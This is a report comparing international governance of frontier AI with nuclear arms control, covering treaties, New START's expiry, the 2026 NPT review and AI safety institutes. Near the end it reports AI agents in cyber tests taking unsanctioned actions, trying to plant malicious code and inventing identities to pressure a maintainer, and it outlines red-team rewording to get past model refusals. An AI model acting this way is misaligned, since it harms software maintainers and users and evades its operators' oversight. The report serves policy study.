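# Who works on the international governance of powerful AI, and how the field compares with nuclear arms control

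## What would it mean to govern AI at the scale of nuclear risk?

International AI governance means the rules, institutions and agreements between states on how people develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). The comparison with nuclear weapons concerns one part of that field, frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The same general-purpose system can draft a letter, write software and answer questions about chemistry, so nobody can tell from its design alone whether its users will do harm with it. Leading systems also soon fall behind newer ones, so whoever writes a rule for frontier AI has to decide which systems it covers and how to update that definition.

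Companies build nearly all powerful AI systems. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, have only ever belonged to states. An international agreement on AI would therefore require governments to make promises to one another and then make companies keep them.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Cold War. Arms control means agreements between states that limit, reduce or regulate weapons, such as the treaties in which Washington and Moscow capped their missiles. Non-proliferation means trying to stop a weapon or dangerous technology from spreading to more states or groups. A government can pursue non-proliferation without arms control, by trying to keep others from getting the bomb while it enlarges its own arsenal. Verification is how one party to an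 agreement checks that another is keeping it. In the nuclear field, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does much of this work. Governments founded it in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear technology and to check that states do not divert material to weapons. The declarations, accounting, monitoring and inspections it relies on for these checks are called safeguards.

An inspector of AI would also need something to measure, and the usual candidate is compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. Researchers count it in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Compute is attractive because it depends on specialised chips, which are physical objects. Klyman and Piliero think AI and nuclear technology are more different than alike, but they accept that an advanced AI model needs advanced chips much as a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. However, counting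 chips does not show how a finished system behaves. Finding that out is the job of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test frontier AI and study its risks, whatever their official names. Experts from different, often rival, states also meet unofficially in Track II dialogues, and what they learn may inform official policy.

### Which dangers people compare with nuclear war

Executives, scientists and officials who compare AI risk with nuclear risk repeatedly cite loss of human control over AI, biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and conflict between states.

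The least familiar risk is loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its developers did not intend and cannot stop. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described a gradual version to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. He warned that AI could outpace institutions and make decisions people could no longer understand or control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Nuclear weapons offer no close counterpart, since a warhead does not make decisions. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in mid-2026 that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", as quoted in *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a page from UNRIC, the UN's regional information centre.

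With biological weapons, a human intends the harm and AI supplies skill the attacker lacks. Bova (2023) reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, listed bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics among the routes to large-scale harm. Regulation is difficult because the dangerous skill overlaps with the useful one. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps scientists design new drug compounds and could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the Security Council at the same September meeting for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons.

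Cyberattacks are harder to place on a nuclear scale. Most cause financial losses and delays but kill nobody. They are comparable to nuclear risk only in the extreme case, where AI does the work of many skilled intruders at once and systems such as power grids or hospitals fail in many places together. Officials now take that case more seriously than they used to. Mediafax's *AI-ul ajunge pe masa Consiliului de Securitate al ONU*, a Romanian news report, describes a debate that has moved since 2023 from the effects of chatbots on jobs and education to automated cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of control.

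In conflicts between states, AI is partly a cause of nuclear danger as well as something to compare with it. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council in November 2026 that integrating AI with nuclear command and control systems would be "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also pointed to the use of AI to select targets in current wars. A commander with minutes to decide could trust a faulty machine assessment and start a war that neither side wanted.

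Everyday AI harms, such as a false news story, a biased loan decision or a chatbot that worsens a user's depression, are individually smaller, and a national regulator or court can usually deal with them. People can observe these harms, debate them and correct the rules. A pandemic or a nuclear exchange may leave no chance to correct anything. Such disasters also cross borders, so a country's own careful rules give it little protection from another country's carelessness. That is why the problem calls for agreements between states.

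Not everyone accepts the division. The Elders, a group of former heads of state and senior officials, argue in a joint statement that "AI safety must be broadened to include its social, political, and economic impact". The UN's scientific panel took a similarly wide view in its preliminary report. *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, lists the panel's concerns as damage to users' mental health, use of AI as a destructive tool, effects on society, the economy and the environment, and the difficulty of controlling the technology. There is a good argument for this breadth, since the everyday harms are already happening and the catastrophic ones remain predictions. Yet the two camps overlap. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, signed both The Elders' text and the best-known warning about extinction. Mary Robinson, a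 former president of Ireland who also signed The Elders' text, later wrote an article with Ahmet Üzümcü, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), which called on the world to govern AI as it has governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases.

### Where the comparison comes from

Two texts published eight days apart in May 2023 shaped the public comparison between AI and nuclear risk. On 22 May, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems dramatically more capable than even artificial general intelligence, a common term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years.

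Their central proposal was that the world would "likely" and "eventually" need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. The agency's powers would begin at a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of AI ability, or at a threshold of resources such as compute. It could then inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers meet safety standards, and restrict how widely they deploy a system and how they secure it. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find the projects it needed to inspect. The three men suggested that companies start by voluntarily adopting parts of the future regime, that individual countries then put it into law, and that the international agency come later.

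They also proposed that the leading developers coordinate, either inside a joint project that major governments would set up or by agreeing to cap how fast the most advanced systems improve each year. They did not want development to stop, and argued that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail.

They proposed letting companies and open-source projects keep building models below a significant threshold without licences or audits, and leaving questions such as what an AI may say to individual countries. They thought the risks of the systems of 2023 were comparable to those of other internet technologies. So although the proposal came from a company that would itself have faced inspection, it would have placed no new international duty on anything the company was then selling. The post also gives no figure for either threshold and doesn't explain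 what would follow if a state turned inspectors away.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released the second text, a single sentence in which signatories urged the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, AI professors from Chinese universities, and academics who study nuclear technology. Leaders from Meta did not sign. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) describes a preamble in which the organisers wrote that experts were already discussing a broad range of AI risks but found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. The organisers kept the statement short to make that easier.

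The sentence is short and names no institution, probability or date, so people who disagree about nearly everything else could sign it. The list of signatories is therefore good evidence that many leading figures took the danger seriously, but it doesn't show much about what they wanted governments to do.

The nuclear comparison was still in use in 2026. At a summit in New Delhi on 19 February, Altman said that the world "urgently" needs to regulate AI, where the earlier word had been "eventually", and that a body similar to the IAEA could coordinate the effort, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026), which drew on the news agency AFP. This may be a smaller role than the one suggested before, since an agency that coordinates need not have the power to inspect, but a brief news report is weak evidence of a change of mind on that point.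 Politicians have made the comparison too. In July 2026 Yvette Cooper, then the British foreign secretary, likened the task to the work on nuclear safety after 1945, according to The National's *'Minimise catastrophes'* (2026).

### Proportion or parity

Governing AI "at the scale of nuclear risk" can mean devoting effort in proportion to the danger AI itself poses, or devoting as much effort as states put into governing nuclear weapons.

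The Center for AI Safety's press release of May 2023 shows how easily different comparisons between AI and nuclear risk can be confused. The signatories endorsed a sentence that ranks AI alongside nuclear war as a priority. The headline put the risk of extinction from AI "on scale with" nuclear war, which is a claim about the size of the danger. Hendrycks said in the release that future AI systems need "the same level of effort" that the world has given to nuclear risk, which, taken literally, is a call for equal effort. A scientist could consistently sign the sentence and reject both the headline and Hendrycks's call.

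Matching effort to the danger is the more sensible aim, but it yields no agreed target because estimates of the danger differ so widely. Klyman and Piliero note that Elon Musk has called AI a significantly higher risk than nuclear weapons. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX". The appropriate effort would be greater than nuclear weapons have received if Musk is right, and close to none if Trump is. Even people who agreed on the probability could disagree about the budget, since the right amount also depends on how much each additional inspector or agreement would reduce the danger.

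Parity has the advantage that outsiders can measure it, because treaties, inspectors and budgets leave records. Choosing the baseline is harder. It should exclude submarines and warheads, which are spending on nuclear weapons but hardly on their governance. It is also unclear which year's nuclear effort AI should match. The Orlando Sentinel's opinion piece *Out Of Control* (2026) claims that society does less to govern AI than it once did to govern nuclear arms, and that people have mostly stopped caring about the modernisation of nuclear forces. If the second claim is right, matching today's nuclear effort would be a modest achievement. Equal spending could also buy much less safety in one field than in the other, for instance if an AI agency had the IAEA's budget but no right to enter a company's premises.

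### Five yardsticks

Comparing budgets alone would therefore be misleading. A fairer comparison would also include legal authority, technical access, staff, and participation by the states that matter.

Legal authority is the power to require, rather than request, something of a state or company. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, member states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. OpenAI's proposed agency would need a similar legal basis for each of its powers, from audits to limits on deployment, first in a treaty and then in the national law that binds companies.

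Technical access is what inspectors can see, measure and test. IAEA inspectors sample nuclear material and install seals and cameras at the sites that states declare. The equivalent in AI might be access to data centres, training records, or the systems themselves before release. Legal authority does not guarantee access. States that join the Biological Weapons Convention renounce an entire class of weapons, but Klyman and Piliero point out that no global agency carries out inspections under it.

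Staff means people with the right skills whose job is this work. The IAEA employs its own inspectors, so it does not have to rely on the word of the governments they visit. A headcount can mislead, because testing models for a government, writing papers about treaties and campaigning for a ban are different jobs, and people who do one cannot simply replace people who do another.

The source of funding matters as well as the amount. IAEA member states pay assessed contributions to the agency's regular budget, so routine inspections do not depend on donations alone. A research group funded by grants can lose its money when a donor's interests change, so it cannot plan an inspection service over decades.

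Participation depends on whether the states with the most dangerous capabilities have joined, which a long list of members can obscure. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear test explosions and opened for signature in 1996, is "not yet in force", in the United Nations' words, because some of the states whose ratification it needs have not ratified it. For AI, fewer states are decisive. Klyman and Piliero estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's compute, so by their estimate an agreement among all other countries would cover less than a third of it. At the Security Council in September 2026, the United States opposed a global regulatory body.

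## How was the nuclear arms control community built, and what does it do?

The nuclear arms control community consists of the officials, scientists, scholars and campaigners who work to limit nuclear weapons and check that states keep their promises about them. It has no headquarters. Governments and private citizens built it without a plan, adding one part at a time from 1946 onwards, often after a crisis or a failed negotiation.

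| Part of the community | Main work | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty bodies | Monitor and inspect on behalf of member states | The IAEA; the test-ban organisation (CTBTO) in Vienna |
| Foreign and defence ministries | Negotiate treaties, decide what the armed forces can give up, and staff inspections under two-country treaties | US State Department; Russian Ministry of Defence |
| National weapons laboratories | Design warheads, and advise on what a treaty would cost and how a state might cheat | Los Alamos and Sandia in the United States |
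| Universities and think tanks | Produce independent analysis and data, and train future officials | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) |
| Campaigns | Put public pressure on governments | International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) |
| Track II dialogues | Let experts from rival states test ideas without committing their governments | Pugwash Conferences |

The weapons laboratories mainly make bombs, but arms control negotiators need their expertise. A negotiator who wants to know whether a small underground nuclear test would go undetected has to ask people who have conducted one. Governments fund these laboratories and can tell them to help, whereas most of the people with equivalent knowledge of frontier AI work for private companies.

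### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The first attempt at international control was the most ambitious. In March 1946 a US government committee published the Acheson–Lilienthal report, whose chief author was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos. Civilian and military nuclear work use the same mines, plants and materials, and the committee doubted that inspectors could keep the two apart. It therefore proposed that an international authority own and run the dangerous facilities.

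Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying existing bombs before setting up controls. Each proposal required the other side to take the first risk. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan got no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

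The IAEA began as a much more modest plan than Baruch's. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, and its statute came into force on 29 July 1957. It would promote and check civilian nuclear work, but it would not own the world's mines and reactors or have the power to disarm anyone. In its early years it could inspect only the material and equipment that states had agreed to place under safeguards, often as a condition of buying them. It can report a violation to the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies.

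In the same month, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. They were responding to a 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and nine others had asked scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. The participants came as individuals, so a Soviet physicist could discuss an idea that Moscow had not approved. Many also advised their governments, so such ideas had some chance of reaching officials.

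The United States had no permanent arms control agency until 26 September 1961, when President Kennedy signed the law creating the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Earlier administrations had assembled negotiating teams as needed. The new agency gave Kennedy a permanent staff of lawyers, scientists and diplomats, and its director could argue for treaties within a government where many people already argued for weapons. The Clinton administration merged the agency into the State Department in 1999.

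During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. The agreement limited no weapons and required no inspectors, which is partly why the two sides reached it so quickly. They and Britain signed the partial test ban on 5 August.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970. It divides its members into five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) and everyone else. The others renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Whether the five have kept that promise has been in dispute ever since.

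### The test ban, from first idea to inspection

The effort to ban nuclear tests shows how the parts of the community work together and how long their work can take.

On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with far more force than its designers expected, and radioactive ash fell on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat. A month later Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. The chemist Linus Pauling delivered a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists to the UN in 1958, and volunteers in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth so that university scientists could measure the strontium-90 that tests had left in them. The campaign against testing used these measurements as evidence and brought the scientists' work to a wider audience.

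Diplomats considering a ban on nuclear tests needed to know whether they could detect secret ones. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva and designed a network of roughly 170 land stations and ten ships. They thought it could detect explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the size of the Hiroshima bomb, though inspectors would have to visit the site of some suspicious tremors. This strengthened the case for a ban, but within months new data from underground tests persuaded the Americans that the experts had been too optimistic. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then gave opponents another argument when he calculated that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

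By early 1963 the dispute had narrowed to the number of inspections. Moscow would accept two or three a year, while Washington wanted at least seven. American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London had suggested sealed, automatic seismic stations as a partial substitute for inspections, and Khrushchev had offered to host three of them. This didn't resolve the dispute, so the negotiators settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect violations with its own equipment. Underground testing continued because a ban on it would have required inspectors.

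A complete ban took another 33 years. From 1976 an international Group of Scientific Experts in Geneva worked out how countries could share seismic data, and later ran worldwide trials. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place American seismologists near the main Soviet test site, access that the US government had failed to negotiate. The US weapons laboratories mattered most near the end. Their directors accepted a total ban in 1995 after the Clinton administration promised to fund simulations and experiments that could keep the warheads reliable without tests.

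Governments finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and set up an organisation in Vienna to verify compliance. Its monitoring network, planned to have 337 stations and laboratories, detects vibrations in the ground, sea and air and samples the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. Members could also send inspectors to a suspicious site if the treaty were in force, but it still needs ratification from nine of the 44 required states, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Inspectors have therefore so far only carried out exercises, including a large one in Jordan in 2014.

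### Did experts or politicians move first?

Experts were ready for the test ban long before politicians were. The same was true of the Baruch Plan, which failed politically even though a careful technical report had come first. But for several other agreements, the politicians were ready before the experts.

The United States and the Soviet Union left the article on safeguards blank when they presented matching drafts of the NPT in August 1967, because they could not yet agree on who would inspect Western Europe. They added the general principle to the article before the treaty opened for signature, but diplomats and technical staff in Vienna did not work out the detailed model for inspections until 1970 and 1971, after the treaty had come into force.

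The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, also depended on a political decision. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed removing these missiles from Europe at Reykjavik in October 1986, but the summit broke down over American plans for missile defence. In the retrospective *40 ročný odkaz z minulosti* (2026), the Slovak blogger Nanias argues that the treaty became possible only in 1987, when Moscow stopped linking the missiles to that dispute. The two leaders signed it on 8 December that year, and by the following July each country's inspectors were visiting the other's missile sites. After the signing, the United States had to create an agency to staff those visits.

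Technical preparation still helped. The INF negotiators could draw on decades of work on satellites and missile counting, and the 1996 test-ban treaty would have been much harder to write without the seismologists' trials. But the record suggests that good verification research rarely causes a political agreement. In AI, people who want to solve verification first and people who want a political deal first can both find a precedent in this history.

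### What the treaties achieved and where they failed

The strongest evidence of success is the decline in the two largest arsenals. Liang and Kimball (2026), in *New START on the Brink*, credit a series of agreements between Washington and Moscow, backed by both American parties, with dramatic reductions since the end of the Cold War. The earlier record is weaker. Benson (2026), in *U.S. and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires*, writes that the treaties that came out of talks in Helsinki and Vienna around 1970 largely prevented an unrestrained build-up for more than half a century. That seems generous to the first of them. The 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers, but both sides put more warheads on each missile, and the total number of warheads in the world kept rising until the mid-1980s.

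New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty in this series. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted the objects on its nose, which the hosts could cover to hide their design. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the warhead limit 74% below that of the 1991 START treaty, but the two treaties counted warheads differently. New START counted a bomber that could carry 16 to 20 weapons as one warhead, and it did not limit warheads in storage. SIPRI counted 12,241 warheads worldwide in January 2025, 90% of them American or Russian, according to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail*.

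The NPT's success is harder to measure because it consists of bombs that states did not build. Kennedy said in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. The treaty probably deserves some of the credit, along with American security guarantees to allies and the expense of a weapons programme. Nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium for its first test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Iraq did join but ran a secret weapons programme anyway, partly at a site that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors saw only what Iraq had declared, and learned about the rest after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then sought wider powers, and in 1997 its board approved an additional protocol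 under which states can give inspectors more information and access. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

Major powers have also withdrawn from treaties. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, in 2002. Moscow had earlier said that a US withdrawal would justify leaving START, yet Russia stayed in and negotiated a further treaty, so the end of one treaty doesn't always end the others. The INF Treaty had led to the destruction of 2,692 missiles by 1991, according to Nanias. It ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a missile that the treaty banned. Inspections under the treaty had stopped in 2001, long before that dispute.

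### What followed the end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, the last date the treaty allowed. On-site inspections had stopped in 2020, when the pandemic began. The United States and Russia used the treaty's only extension in 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

President Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's central limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied, according to Liang (2026), *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Officials from the two countries had also reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding in Abu Dhabi. The Federation of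 American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that neither president had agreed to it, and that the report of the talks did not make clear whether it would include verification. Without inspectors, each side would have to judge the other's compliance mainly by satellite, and satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile.

The US government wants a broader treaty than New START. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state responsible for arms control, complained that New START ignored Russia's larger stock of tactical weapons, and he wanted to address the growth of China's arsenal. These are real gaps, but filling them requires China, whose disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said in February that Beijing would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage". China has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each, and it wants them to cut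 first. Waiting for a broader treaty also carries a risk. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team on New START, warned the Senate that if the United States started adding warheads, Russia could add them to its existing missiles faster.

Little happened for the next six months. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined to hold a dialogue under current conditions. On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

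Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first talks between leaders on nuclear arms control since the expiry. Their joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". It promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but sets no date, format or limit on weapons. Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis-communication mechanism among the three, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. The mechanism would be a three-way version of the one Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. China's willingness to discuss nuclear risks with both rivals is still some progress. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, thought the summit could at best begin a process leading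 to sustained negotiations, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*.

### The 2026 review conference and Iran

NPT members meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that consensus was out of reach and did not put the final draft forward.

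A major obstacle was a paragraph stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that, according to diplomats, the American delegation insisted on keeping language about Iran. Iran refused to accept it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The text failed even though negotiators had already weakened it elsewhere. They had dropped an expression of concern about North Korea's programme and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, The Straits Times reported.

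Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them. Earlier conferences support this view. The sticking point in 2015 was a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 it was Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. ICAN's Seth Shelden instead blamed the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies for expanding arsenals and frustrating disarmament. Both explanations can be true, because a regional dispute does more damage when many members already think the nuclear powers have broken their side of the bargain.

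Viet called a third failure "disastrous". But the treaty and its safeguards obligations remain legally in force without a final document, as they have since members last agreed on one in 2010. A withdrawal by Iran would do more direct harm. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in 2025, and its parliament has bills for leaving the NPT, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*. In November 2026 the head of parliament's national security committee said members would pass one quickly if the country's leaders decided to leave. The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal.

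## Which official bodies work on the risks of powerful AI?

Officials who test frontier AI mostly depend on an invitation from the company that built it, whereas IAEA inspectors can enter a nuclear plant because its government has accepted a legal duty to let them in. The European Union and China can compel AI companies to cooperate, but only over products offered on their own markets. At the international level, officials and scientists compare testing methods and summarise research, but no global body is responsible for examining companies' models.

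### The British and American institutes

The British government opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI studies what frontier models can do, especially in areas such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and advises ministers. It is a research body, so it cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a launch, but leading American companies give it access voluntarily. It can also test models without permission if their developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system), because anyone can download them.

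AISI publishes evaluation software and many of its findings. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, called the institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report the most robust public evidence from any government body on the speed of AI progress. She was praising her own institute's work, but few other governments have published enough to rival it.

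Testing carries its own risks. In July 2026 AISI ran 122 cyber tests on AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported that some agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code. AISI found no resulting harm, disclosed the incident and later tightened its security. Any new international evaluator would face the same problem and need secure facilities as well as skilled staff.

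The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses the president's preferred term for AI. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company.

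By November 2026 the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two unnamed former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared politicians would tone down its findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money.

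The centre still publishes some work. In October it joined two security agencies in publishing ten practices for incidents in which an AI agent breaks its operator's rules without being told to. The agencies asked companies to share details of such incidents and near-misses voluntarily, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The company Scale AI also released a 600-question chemistry test it developed with the centre. Scale tried the test on about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports. This work is useful, but another government deciding whether to trust a new American model would learn more from the centre's own assessment of that model.

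The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and cyber defence, now has a central role in American AI testing. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets the NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

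The White House finalised the details of its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers refuse to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. A model that is dangerous mainly because of its biological capabilities could escape review, since the threshold concerns cyber abilities. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, which leaves no outside expert to catch its mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess models, since they do not depend on AI companies for money.

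American officials have been inconsistent about incident reporting. In October the president's Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A month later its members recommended that agencies limit companies' legal liability for 12 months to encourage reporting, according to a Bloomberg account carried by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. In December six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

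### One model from test to release

Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 is a good example of what can happen when outside testers find a problem.

Anthropic controlled access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and let AISI test both before launch. In such arrangements, the company usually keeps the weights on its own computers and gives evaluators a private connection to a nearly finished model, under agreed confidentiality terms.

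Evaluators test what the model can do and how easily a user can get past its refusals. To measure ability, they may give it problems with known answers or have it try to break into a simulated computer network and see how far it gets. They also need to draw out its best performance, for instance by giving it better tools or instructions, because a weak test makes a model look safer than it is. To test refusals, they act as attackers and keep rewording forbidden requests until the model complies.

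A member of the House of Lords said in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* exchange on national security that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of both models, including some that might let users get instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch.

The company and the institute normally see the results first, and the public learns only what they choose to publish, sometimes after the model's release. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned attacks through software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. It is reasonable to withhold some details, because a full account of how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as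 possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while keeping such details private.

AISI could not stop Anthropic from releasing Fable 5. Before the release, a member of parliament had asked what the government could do if AISI judged that a model posed a serious risk of helping people build weapons of mass destruction. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied in January that the government believed in regulating AI at the point of use, and referred to existing sector-specific laws (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That answer is weak because such a model becomes dangerous as soon as it is available for anyone to use.

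The US government did stop the model, three days after its launch. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it exported or transferred either model, including to any foreign person anywhere. The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Two weeks later the Commerce Department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and withdrew the remaining controls less than three weeks after the original order, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026).

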